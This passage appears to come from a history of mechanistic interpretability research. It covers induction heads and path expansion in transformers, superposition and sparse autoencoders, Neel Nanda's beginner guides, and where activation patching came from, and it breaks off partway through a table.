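With no attention layers there is only one path, straight from the embedding to the unembedding. The best such a model can do is learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Now take a model with two layers of 12 heads each. Write *a*₁ to *a*₁₂ for the heads in the first layer, *b*₁ to *b*₁₂ for those in the second, and 1 for skipping a layer:

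(1 + *a*₁ + … + *a*₁₂)(1 + *b*₁ + … + *b*₁₂)

Multiplying this out gives 13 × 13 = 169 paths.

| Path | Number | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Skips both layers | 1 | A prediction from the current token alone |
| Goes through one head | 24 | Information from the tokens that head attends to |
| Goes through a first-layer head, then a second-layer head | 144 | Information that moves between tokens in two hops |

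The model's logits are the sum of these 169 contributions, and a researcher can examine each one separately. Elhage and colleagues found that the two-hop paths had little effect on the quality of the predictions in the two-layer model they studied. That leaves 25 paths, and those through the second-layer heads mattered most. Larger models are much less manageable because the number of paths grows so quickly. By the same arithmetic, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads would have about 23 trillion.

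Holding the attention patterns fixed ignores the fact that what the first layer writes to the stream can change which positions the second layer attends to. Elhage and colleagues therefore expanded the attention scores in the same way. A first-layer head can affect a second-layer head's queries, keys or values, and they named these effects Q-, K- and V-composition. The 144 two-hop paths are V-composition. K-composition was the important one in the small models, and they found that these models used it mainly for one purpose.

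### Induction heads

An induction head continues a sequence that has appeared before. Suppose a text has mentioned "Dursley", which the model reads as the two tokens "Durs" and "ley", and the latest token is another "Durs". The model then predicts "ley" in three steps:

1. When the name first appeared, a first-layer head that always attends to the previous token copied "Durs" into the residual stream at "ley".
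2. At the new "Durs", the induction head in the second layer uses the current token as its query. Its keys come from what the first-layer head copied, so the key at the old "ley" contains "Durs". The two match, and the head attends to the old "ley".
3. The head's OV circuit copies "ley" and raises its logit.

A single layer cannot do this, because its key at "ley" is computed from "ley" alone. One-layer models copy more crudely. They attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next, based on statistics learned in training, and make those tokens more likely.

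The usual notation shows only that the first-layer head attends to the previous token, whatever that token is. The expansion shows what the head is for, because one term in the induction head's attention score takes its query directly from the current token and its key through the previous-token head. If the theory is right, the matrix in that term should match tokens with themselves, and the induction head's OV matrix should copy them. Elhage and colleagues tested both predictions using eigenvalues, which should be mostly positive for a matrix that maps tokens to themselves. All the induction heads scored extremely high on both tests. They also worked on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary statistics about language are no help.

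In the follow-up paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) made the much bigger claim that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, by which they meant that models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They analysed 34 transformers during training and disabled heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed at the same point in training as a sharp improvement in in-context learning, and changes to the architecture that shifted one also shifted the other. By their own assessment, they had strong causal evidence for small attention-only models, but mainly correlational evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models.

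Later work has strengthened the causal case in somewhat larger models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), switching off all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial token sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model's performance also fell sharply but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. Because the sequences were artificial, the results are weaker evidence about ordinary text.

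### New findings and old algebra

The induction head mechanism and several findings about one-layer models were new. Elhage and colleagues showed that one-layer models work largely as tables of "skip-trigrams", in which an earlier token and the current one make a third token more likely to come next. In one such model, 10 of the 12 heads were mostly copying.

The rewriting also explained a strange kind of error. A head that has learned to continue "keep … in" with "mind" and "keep … at" with "bay" must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Its QK circuit only links "keep" with "in" and "at", and its OV circuit only links "keep" with "mind" and "bay", so nothing in the head links all three words. Writing the head as two matrices shows why the error is almost inevitable. This is good evidence for the value of the notation, because the error would baffle someone who saw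 only the model's output.

Most of the algebra was older. Nine months earlier, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, had split attention networks into the same sum of paths. They had merged the same pairs of matrices, and even used the label "QK" for one of the products. For a network with *L* layers of *H* heads, their formula for the number of paths through exactly *l* heads is

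C(*L*, *l*) · *H*ˡ

where C(*L*, *l*) is the number of ways to choose *l* layers out of *L*. With two layers of 12 heads it gives 1, 24 and 144. They noted that other researchers had already described ResNets, a family of image networks, as collections of shallow networks in much the same way.

Elhage and colleagues say the most striking earlier example of their ideas is in work by Dong and colleagues. They trace the residual stream back to networks from Jürgen Schmidhuber's group. They also credit the "logit lens", a pseudonymous blogger's method of applying the unembedding to the stream partway through a model to see how its prediction was developing. Other researchers had visualised attention patterns and linked individual heads to grammar. Elhage and colleagues thought their own contribution was to apply this kind of thinking to mechanistic interpretability.

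Dong and colleagues' paper comes closest to a control experiment. They had the path expansion but did not find induction heads, because they were asking what happens to attention without the connections that let information skip a layer. They proved that all the token vectors then become identical extremely quickly as layers are added. So the algebra alone was not enough to find induction heads. Someone also had to interpret its terms (which tokens a head attends to, what it copies) and examine the weights of trained models with that interpretation in mind.

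It is harder to say whether the team needed the rewriting to find induction heads. The heads leave a visible stripe in diagrams of the attention pattern, and Olsson and colleagues later defined them purely by their behaviour because analysing the weights of large models was too complicated. The contributions statement in "A Mathematical Framework" credits Olah with the foundational ideas and the discovery of induction heads, and describes a year in which theory and experiments developed together. But the stripe shows only which tokens a head attends to, not how the model computes that pattern. In *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field that also records complaints about its neglect of earlier research, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) say the advance was to move from describing individual heads to interpreting how pairs of them interact, which is where the notation was most useful.

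### What the framework left out

The largest omission was the MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. The framework could explain less than the remaining third, because many attention heads interact with MLP layers. Elhage and colleagues called this a major weakness.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" leaves out MLP layers because their neurons apply a nonlinear function to their inputs, which prevents the algebraic expansion from continuing through them. In a one-layer model with an MLP, path expansion still shows which tokens excite a neuron and how that neuron affects the logits, but this helps only if the neuron represents something recognisable. The team had found few such neurons and suspected that the cause was superposition, the overlapping storage of more features than a network has dimensions.

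Elhage and colleagues claimed only a limited understanding of even one-layer attention-only models. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the full OV table for one head has some 2.5 billion entries. They compared their knowledge of these models to knowing how to query a large database. How the database works is no mystery, but it contains far too much for anyone to hold in their head.

One consequence of the mathematics also failed in practice. Rotating the residual stream and adjusting every matrix that touches it would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so no individual coordinate should have special significance. In March 2023 the Transformer Circuits Thread reported that some coordinates do, and provisionally attributed this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that scales each coordinate separately. The algebra describes the transformer correctly but cannot be used to predict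 the effects of training.

The paper also needed a correction, because a bug in the team's software had distorted the diagram of how heads in the two-layer model combine. The previous-token head was as important as before, but two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to several recent tokens, so the mechanism was more complicated than first reported.

### Cost and credit

Four core researchers took about a year to develop the framework, and the paper lists 25 authors. The team trained the models and built software for inspecting them and for drawing interactive diagrams. Olah drafted the text, Nanda made what the contributions statement calls "major pedagogical improvements", and several colleagues tested ways of explaining the ideas. The team also recorded the *Transformer Circuit Videos*, which they asked viewers to take "with a big grain of salt".

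The paper reduced the field's research debt but also created some, because many readers must have found it hard to follow. In *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Nanda called it his favourite of the papers he had worked on, but also "very long and dense and at times confusing". He recorded a three-hour read-through of it with commentary.

Elhage and colleagues published the paper themselves, without journal or conference review. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, they would previously have submitted to Distill, which was by then on hiatus. They got detailed comments from outside researchers before publication, and the page has a section for later corrections and replications. Distill's editors had recommended something close to this a few months earlier. It probably helped that the authors worked for the company that hosted the site, so they did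 not need an outside committee to accept a web page as a publication.

The paper quickly earned credit, though much of it was for the discovery of induction heads. A forum post titled *transformer circuits* praised the paper and its videos as the most exciting progress in interpretability since the original Circuits work, and called induction heads the "signature finding". A commenter thought the paper was "head-and-shoulders, the best language model interpretability work to date". Individual authors were recognized too. In 2023 the AI safety podcast AXRP interviewed Nanda about this paper and others he had helped to write.

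### The vocabulary in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers adopted the redescription as well as the discovery. The survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (2024) defines the residual stream and the QK and OV matrices in its glossary, alongside other basic terms. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) builds on what it calls "the standard transformer-circuits framework" to explain how models track what characters in a story believe. This kind of use counts most in favour of Olah and Carter's argument.

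The notation has also been useful to people designing new models. Rotary attention is a common method that encodes the distance between two tokens by rotating queries and keys, and *RoVE* (2026) proposes rotating the values as well. In the framework's notation, one short formula shows which half of the head has changed. The effective OV matrix gains a rotation between its two factors, so what a head copies now depends on how far away it is copying from.

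Researchers now study induction heads in their own right. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied how training produces them in a simplified transformer on a minimal task. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional part of the space of possible weights. In their experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the emergence of an induction head, and the time it took to emerge grew with the square of the text's length.

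Other researchers have had to adapt the framework to models with MLP layers. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) applies "path expansion" to a two-layer model that has them, but uses the term in a slightly different sense. It counts 15 direct connections between components rather than complete routes from input to output, because the nonlinear functions in the MLP layers would interrupt those routes.

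Anthropic's own researchers have changed the framework more. Olah revisited it in terms of features in the July 2025 *Circuits Updates*. An article on the Transformer Circuits Thread that month kept the QK matrix but split the queries and keys into features. Multiplying these out gives a list of feature pairs and the amount each pair adds to the attention score.

A 2026 article, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, casts doubt on the 2021 paper's method of looking for interesting behaviour by searching the expanded matrices for their largest entries. It describes a one-layer transformer with an MLP, whose 2.9 million parameters expand into about 331 million virtual weights. After "ACETYLCHOLIN", the model should predict the final "E", but the largest direct weight from the last token, "IN", favours "utions". Because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data,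 this weight only makes predictions worse. It seems to be a side effect of fitting so many connections through a narrow residual stream.

Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so a researcher who examines only the largest ones can miss important circuits and find spurious ones. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the model's output raised its prediction error by only 0.01 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.4 bits). Virtual weights are still worth studying, but researchers need to check what each one does on real text.

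The attention head may not be the right unit either. In 2025, researchers writing on the Transformer Circuits Thread asked how far features are spread across several heads in a layer, and whether where a head attends and what it copies are "naturally coupled". The 2021 paper treated those as separate questions, which is mathematically sound. But if training tends to link the two, researchers may understand a model better by studying them together.

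## "Toy Models of Superposition": a small model that supplied a vocabulary

Nine months after "A Mathematical Framework", Anthropic researchers published an explanation of what had stopped them at the MLP layers. Many neurons in a language model are polysemantic: each responds to several unrelated things, so labelling its neurons isn't enough to understand the network. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks small enough to understand completely. Polysemantic neurons appeared when a network used superposition, fitting in extra features by letting them overlap.

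The team acknowledged that superposition was not a new idea. Earlier interpretability papers, including *Zoom In*, had suggested it, and mathematicians study a closely related problem called compressed sensing. But as far as the team knew, nobody had unambiguously shown superposition happening in a neural network. The paper gave researchers a demonstration and a picture of something they already suspected, and many of them chose their next experiments based on it.

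### The model

The toy model compresses a list of numbers and then tries to recover it. Each of the *n* numbers in the list *x* is the strength of one feature. It is zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix *W* squeezes the list into *m* dimensions, and the transpose of the same matrix expands it again:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*) = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

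ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and *b* is a list of adjustable offsets. Each column of *W* is the direction in which the network stores one feature. Training minimises the squared difference between *x* and *x*′, weighted by each feature's importance. Elhage and colleagues generated the data themselves, so they knew the true features, which nobody knows for a real language model.

Without the ReLU, the network gives a dimension to each of the *m* most important features and drops the rest. The ReLU makes a difference only when features are rare. With five features and two dimensions, a network stores just the two most important features if all five are always active. If each is absent 80% of the time, it stores four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five, arranged in a pentagon.

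### Two features in one dimension

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to work by hand. Suppose two features are each on (1) or off (0), independently, and each is on 5% of the time. The network has only one number in which to store both. It can store the first feature minus the second, so that a positive number means the first feature is on and a negative number means the second is on.

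| Features on | How often | Number stored | Read back as | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90.25% | 0 | Neither | 0 |
| First only | 4.75% | 1 | First only | 0 |
| Second only | 4.75% | −1 | Second only | 0 |
| Both | 0.25% | 0 | Neither | 2 |

Sharing fails only when both features are on, so the expected error is 0.0025 × 2 = 0.005. If the network gives the dimension to the first feature instead, it misses the second whenever the second is on, so the expected error is 0.05, ten times as much. If each feature is on with probability *p*, the errors are 2*p*² and *p*, so sharing is better whenever *p* is below one half.

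The ReLU is essential here because it turns the −1 that the second feature produces in the reading for the first into 0. Shi and colleagues calculate that the best purely linear reader explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, while the ReLU explains about 95% in this example.

The same arithmetic extends to importance. Suppose errors on the second feature count *I* times as much as errors on the first. Sharing then gives an average loss of (1 + *I*)*p*², and dropping the second feature gives *Ip*, so sharing is better only if *I* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). When the features are on 5% of the time, the network should drop the second feature if it is less than 1/19 as important as the first, drop the first if the second is more than 19 times as important, and share otherwise. At 30%, the range for sharing shrinks to between 3/7 and 7/3, and at 50% it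 disappears.

Elhage and colleagues found similar boundaries in trained networks and called them a phase change, because the best solution jumps from one arrangement to another. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, without the offsets, and found an arrangement they had missed. When both features are common and important, the network may store them in the same direction and confuse them.

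### Pentagons and other shapes

In a model with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features formed small geometric groups. An opposite pair gives each feature half a dimension, a triangle two-thirds, a tetrahedron three-quarters and a pentagon two-fifths. The ReLU removes negative interference when only one feature is active, but positive interference increases the loss, so training pushes the features' directions apart, rather like electric charges spreading out over a sphere.

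Elhage and colleagues thought these shapes might be "too elegant to be true" outside their toy model, and later work seems to support their caution. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), Shi and colleagues study features that tend to occur together, as real ones do, and report that in some conditions their models form clusters and rings instead.

Another experiment tested whether networks could compute with overlapping features as well as store them. The team trained a network to calculate the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. When features were rare enough, the network shared neurons among many more features, and every neuron became highly polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues speculated that real networks might be noisy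 simulations of much larger, sparser ones.

The paper lists 16 authors, but its experiments took little effort to repeat. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI replicated many of the results from an early draft, and the two OpenAI researchers found them "surprisingly easy to replicate". Anthropic published the researchers' comments with the paper, a practice inspired partly by Distill's discussion articles. Few of the later claims about large models have been checked as quickly and independently.

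### From the toy model to sparse autoencoders

Elhage and colleagues proposed three ways to deal with superposition: build models without it, find the overlapping directions in a finished model, or change the model to make those directions easier to find. The second became the standard approach, although they had warned that it would be a huge engineering problem for a large model.

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of many more directions, with only a few active at once. Researchers call the strengths of these directions latents and the set of directions a dictionary. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many latents.

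Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI company Conjecture, said the paper inspired their early attempt to recover features with an autoencoder. The autoencoder learned features almost identical to the true ones in artificial data, but their first results from a small language model were inconclusive. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic and, separately, Cunningham and colleagues reported interpretable latents in language models.

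Work on sparse autoencoders grew quickly in 2024. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues separated the choice of which latents to activate from the estimate of their strength, which the usual penalty had biased downwards. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first released in 2024, applied sparse autoencoders to its Claude 3 Sonnet model. The largest dictionary had 34 million latents, of which about 12 million were in use. OpenAI researchers trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Google DeepMind released more than 400 autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, and training them took over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. By early 2025, sparse autoencoders had been "the hot topic" of mechanistic interpretability for a year and a half, according to *takeaways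 from our recent work on sae probing*.

Most of the ingredients were much older. Neuroscientists had used sparse coding since the 1990s, and Shi and colleagues note that Arora and colleagues (2018) had already used it to split the vectors of ambiguous words into separate senses. As with path expansion, the mathematics existed before most people in interpretability had a reason to use it. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) says that work on superposition led to sparse autoencoders, and treats that history as a model for its own research programme. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) teaches superposition first, then presents sparse autoencoders as a way to recover what superposition mixes together.

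### What counts as a feature

By construction, the toy model's features are directions, they are rarely active, and there is a definite number of them. Researchers who interpret a sparse autoencoder's latents as a real model's features usually assume something similar, but they cannot check this against the ground truth.

Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of "feature". Defining it as any function of the input would count arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". Defining it as a property that humans understand would exclude anything a model discovers before people do. They settled provisionally on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They admitted that this definition was slightly circular and gave little help with features that nobody had yet observed in a neuron of their own. They cited Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of mathematics,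 on the importance of rethinking definitions, and warned against committing to one too early.

Many researchers still committed to the hypothesis that features are directions, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions that correspond to interpretable concepts. This definition turns the hypothesis into a convention that no experiment can disprove.

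The hypothesis passed an early test. Researchers had trained a transformer on moves from the board game Othello and found that a small neural network could recover which squares were black and which were white, but a linear readout could not. Olah suggested that the model might still represent the board linearly, using different features. Nanda then found that it represented whether each piece belonged to the current player or the opponent, and that a linear readout could recover this well. The result also shows how flexible the hypothesis is, because, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledged, whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

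Other results fit the toy model less well. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which language models arranged days of the week and months of the year in circles, each of which takes two dimensions. Replacing the activations in those two dimensions changed the models' answers on two tasks, so the models were using the circles. Another model represented a character count along a curve. A sparse autoencoder can only approximate a curve, using many separate latents, so one quantity looks like many features.

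These findings don't refute superposition, since a circle might result from squeezing correlated one-dimensional features into a small space, and curved features can overlap too. *Scaling Monosemanticity* called higher-dimensional features in superposition "quite plausible", and said the theory was useful but "still isn't that tested".

The evidence for sparsity is also mixed. The dictionaries in *Scaling Monosemanticity* left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Engels and colleagues fitted a curve for one layer of a Gemma 2 model, which suggested that about 19% would remain unexplained however large the dictionary became. They proposed that part of this remainder is dense, meaning that it does not consist of rarely active features. The 19% is an extrapolation, though, and better autoencoders might reduce it.

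The count matters because Elhage and colleagues hoped that a list of every feature in a model would let researchers begin to show that certain kinds of harmful behaviour were absent. Dictionaries do not provide such a list. The researchers who released the Gemma 2 autoencoders warned that many latents probably overlap, so 30 million latents would not establish that there were 30 million features. Makelov and colleagues found that, in an artificial example with exactly two true features, a random dictionary of 1,000 latents scored better on the training objective than the best dictionary of two. An autoencoder can therefore split a feature into pieces just because doing so improves its training score.

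### Absorption

A related failure, called absorption, makes a latent unreliable even when its label looks right. Suppose two features are "dog" and "poodle", so the second never occurs without the first. A faithful dictionary has a latent for each and uses both whenever a poodle appears. Another dictionary has a "dog" latent and a second latent whose direction is the sum of "dog" and "poodle". This second dictionary reconstructs the same inputs equally well but needs only one latent for a poodle, so the sparsity penalty favours it.

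The "dog" latent now doesn't activate for poodles. Someone who checked the inputs that activate it most strongly would see only dogs and have no reason to suspect that it misses some. Chanin and colleagues derived this effect mathematically. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) lists it as the typical pitfall of the method and recommends checking how many cases a latent misses, as well as how many it gets right.

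Researchers have reduced absorption with Matryoshka autoencoders, which contain nested dictionaries that must each reconstruct the activations without help from the larger ones. In tests of whether latents could identify a word's first letter, this design cut the absorption score from 0.49 to 0.05 but lowered explained variance by two percentage points. A dictionary can still be misleading in ways that nobody has thought to test.

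### Practical tests

The sharpest criticism came from people who had worked extensively on the method. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported trying to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised in ways absent from the training data. Their baseline, a simple classifier called a linear probe trained directly on the model's activations, was almost perfect. A single autoencoder latent could not fit the training examples. About 20 latents could, but they did noticeably worse than the probe on the new disguises. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

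The team stopped prioritising basic research on sparse autoencoders and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. They also doubted whether a model contains a set of "true concepts" for an autoencoder to find. Their criticism is unusually credible because several of them had helped build the tools. However, a probe is trained on labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, which gives it an advantage. The experiment also assumed that a classifier based on a few concepts would handle new disguises better, which might be false even if the dictionary were perfect.

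Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tried many more tasks and found no combination of autoencoders and simpler methods that consistently beat the simpler methods alone. Promising results kept disappearing when they looked harder for a strong baseline. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises a more basic problem. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. Those tests evidently measured something other than the discovery of features, although tests that edit a model's behaviour through a few latents can distinguish the two kinds of autoencoder.

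Defenders reply that these were the wrong tasks. *Position* (2025) recommends using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, arguing that they have failed on concepts the researcher had already named but succeeded at finding unexpected ones. The DeepMind results partly support this, because the autoencoders quickly exposed misleading patterns in the team's own data. But Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results on that kind of task with simpler tools.

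Sparse autoencoders have also had newer successes against proper baselines. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses latents to match mathematical statements written in different formal languages. In a test with a Gemma 2 model, the method beat every baseline at every layer and dictionary size tried. It worked only when rare latents counted for more than common ones. A random dictionary given the same weighting did worse than the ordinary activations on every task, so the autoencoder had learned something useful, at least for this purpose.

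### Evidence for superposition itself

Neither a poor autoencoder nor the presence of polysemantic neurons shows whether a network uses superposition. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls superposition "a widely accepted explanation" for polysemantic neurons, but there are at least two others. First, if a network stores two features at right angles but rotates both by 45 degrees relative to its neurons, each neuron responds to both features even though the features do not overlap. Second, polysemantic neurons can arise by accident. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes work by Lecomte and colleagues in which random starting weights put several features on one neuron and training reinforced the arrangement, although the network had ample room to keep them separate. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained model.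 In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

Some of the best evidence for it comes from scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls as the model grows. If many features point in roughly random directions in *m* dimensions, the squared overlap between two of them averages 1/*m*, so doubling the width halves the interference. Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that the error caused by interference should therefore fall in proportion to 1/*m*, and confirmed this in a toy model. In openly available language models, they measured an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1.

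The match is impressive because the toy model was not designed to predict it. But Liu and colleagues treated every token as a feature and looked for overlap only in the final step that turns activations into predictions, not in the middle layers, where most interpretability research takes place. Other mechanisms could also produce a similar exponent.

Experiments provide some causal evidence that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. As superposition formed, the toy models became more than three times as vulnerable. In a later experiment, Stevinson and colleagues gave a small network enough dimensions for every class to have its own, and all 1,000 attempts to fool it failed. The networks were artificial, so these results show that superposition can cause vulnerability, not that it is the usual cause.

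### Faster and narrower

*Toy Models of Superposition* probably did both. It turned a vague complaint about messy neurons into a problem with a known mathematical form, and within about two years researchers had taken the proposed solution from artificial data to some of the largest language models. Anthropic's money and the growing interest in language models must have helped, but the Conjecture team's account strongly suggests that the paper had an effect too.

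The narrowing is clearest in how researchers measured success. For years they mostly reported how accurately and sparsely an autoencoder reconstructed activations, which is a sensible measure only if features are sparse directions. They rarely compared autoencoders with simpler methods until 2025. Yet "Toy Models of Superposition" included an appendix on multi-dimensional features and a long list of open questions, including how realistic its toy models were. Researchers adopted the paper's picture of features much more widely than its caveats, which is roughly the danger Nguyen sees in clarity.

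But the paper's clarity also helped critics of autoencoders. Makelov and colleagues exposed splitting the same way Elhage and colleagues had demonstrated superposition, by inventing data with known features and checking what the model learned. The mathematics of absorption also starts from known features. Without a precise claim about what features are, it would have been much harder to say that the autoencoders were getting them wrong.

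How much the narrowing held back other research depends on what people would otherwise have done, and a count of interpretability papers by method from 2020 to 2026 would help show this. If work on probes and other approaches shrank as sparse autoencoders took off, the explanation diverted effort, but if that work kept growing, the explanation mainly attracted new people. Whether superposition was the right scientific focus needs a different test. Shi and colleagues suggest changing a model's width or the frequency of its features and checking whether interference predicts the change in the model's error. If it does throughout a real language model, concentrating on superposition will look like good judgement even if sparse autoencoders turn out to be the wrong tool.

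## Beginners' guides and the meaning of "mechanistic"

In 2022, a newcomer to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal workings, had to piece the basics together from research papers. Neel Nanda, one of the researchers behind "A Mathematical Framework", wrote a series of free guides to make the basics easier to learn. By the time AXRP interviewed him in early 2023, he had left Anthropic and was doing independent research as well as producing teaching material.

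The guides helped bring people into the field. They also gave readers an idea of when it began and what belonged to it, and some researchers who had been studying language models for years disputed both.

### A glossary against research debt

Nanda wrote *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* (2022) to "resolve some research debt", using Olah and Carter's term. He thought the field's papers were mostly well written but not designed as an introduction to the whole subject, and the jargon was scattered across them. The glossary starts with features, circuits and superposition, reviews linear algebra and how training works, then covers transformers, the main techniques and a list of models worth studying.

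Virtual weights were a central idea in the 2021 paper he had helped write, but he called the paper's explanation of them confusing and advised readers not to dwell on them. He also warned that "feature" and "circuit" were fuzzy terms.

In at least one place he went beyond tidying, by separating superposition into two kinds and naming them. "Bottleneck" superposition happens where a model only stores information. A residual stream with 768 dimensions has to represent about 50,000 possible tokens, so some overlap is unsurprising. "Neuron" superposition happens where the model computes, and he expected it to be harder for the model to manage, because one feature can disturb the calculation of another. *Toy Models of Superposition* had experiments on both, so this was a modest improvement, but it is the kind of reworking Olah and Carter had in mind.

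Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* gave beginners problems to work on next, grouped under headings such as toy language models, circuits in real models and superposition. Thurston had drawn people into his second field partly by leaving them theorems to prove, and Nanda deliberately did something similar. One reader turned the list into a *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability*, so that people could scan the problems quickly and avoid duplicating each other's work. For those who felt unqualified, Nanda and Smith wrote a guide to the prerequisites, arguing that people "wildly overestimate" the skills they need.

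### Software and exercises

Nanda also created TransformerLens, a free software library for experimenting on language models. It loads an open model such as GPT-2 and lets the user record or replace any of its activations as it runs. He based much of the design on Garcon, a tool that Anthropic's researchers used internally, so people outside the company got something like the tools used for the Transformer Circuits papers. The library comes with worked examples, and the glossary links to them where it explains each technique.

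The ARENA course teaches the same material through programming exercises, with interpretability tutorials by Callum McDougall. Learners fill in the missing parts of a program and run tests to check their answers. They first build a small transformer from scratch, then learn to inspect one, and can go on to activation patching and sparse autoencoders. Yorgey objected to explanations on the grounds that people need to struggle with concrete examples. ARENA gives learners that struggle, which may be why Nanda ranks coding above reading papers in his later advice to beginners.

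### Reach and credit

There is little public evidence of how many people these guides reached. On LessWrong, a forum where readers vote on posts, the introduction to the open problems scored 108 and the next four posts in the series scored between 16 and 40. These scores measure approval from a small, keen audience, not how many people learned anything.

Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, count Nanda's work among the most accessible introductions but complain that these were "scattered in a blog or list format". Nanda had written the glossary two years earlier because the terms were scattered too. In their 2026 position paper, Lan and colleagues describe Nanda's writing and ARENA as very helpful. They cite Nanda in the references but credit ARENA with a web link in a footnote, which citation counts generally miss. A course can therefore train many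 of a field's researchers while its makers get little credit by the usual measures.

Nanda runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, introduced him as one of the field's founding figures. The guides probably helped, but he had also worked on induction heads and published research of his own, so nobody can say how much of his career he owes to explaining. When 80,000 Hours asked how he had achieved so much so early, he said it was "mostly luck", and that someone who joins a tiny field just before it grows can quickly become one of its most experienced people. His career fits the milder version of Olah and Carter's complaint, that explainers can get credit but cannot count on it.

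### Where activation patching came from

The best-known error in the glossary concerns activation patching, one of the two techniques Nanda recommended most to beginners. A researcher runs a model on two prompts that differ in one detail, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", then reruns the second prompt with one internal value replaced by the value from the first. If the model's answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that value carried information about which landmark the prompt named.

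Repeating this across a model shows where information travels. In *Attribution Patching*, a long post from early 2023, Nanda used the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". In the second prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". Up to about layer 7, patching the residual stream restores "Mary" only at the third name, the one word that differs between the prompts. Around layers 7 and 8, the information moves to the last word, where the model makes its prediction.

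According to the glossary, the ROME paper introduced the technique. In that 2022 study, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues used it to locate facts in a model before editing them. But Saphra and Wiegreffe point out in "Mechanistic?" that Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues had each applied the method to neural networks in 2020. Vig and colleagues studied gender bias by comparing prompts such as "The nurse washed" and "The doctor washed". They swapped in the activations of one component at a time to see how much of the bias passed through it. They took the idea from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step.

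Nanda corrected the history in the 2023 post, where he named the gender-bias study as the earliest example he had seen and explained that he had first come across the method in the ROME paper. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) also credits Vig and colleagues. But the glossary didn't change, and the copy on his website still credited ROME in May 2026. Lan and colleagues also cite the ROME paper for activation patching that year. An explainer can spread an error for years after its author has corrected it elsewhere, especially if beginners treat it as the standard reference.

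The mistake deprived two groups of some credit, but it may also have hidden something useful. Patching can give misleading results when components work together, as Nanda explained in 2023. Suppose a model needs two pieces of information, A and B, and a researcher patches only A:

| How the model uses A and B | Put the correct A into the failing run | Put the wrong A into the working run |
|---|---|---|
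| It needs both | Nothing changes | The answer breaks |
| Either is enough | The answer is restored | Nothing changes |

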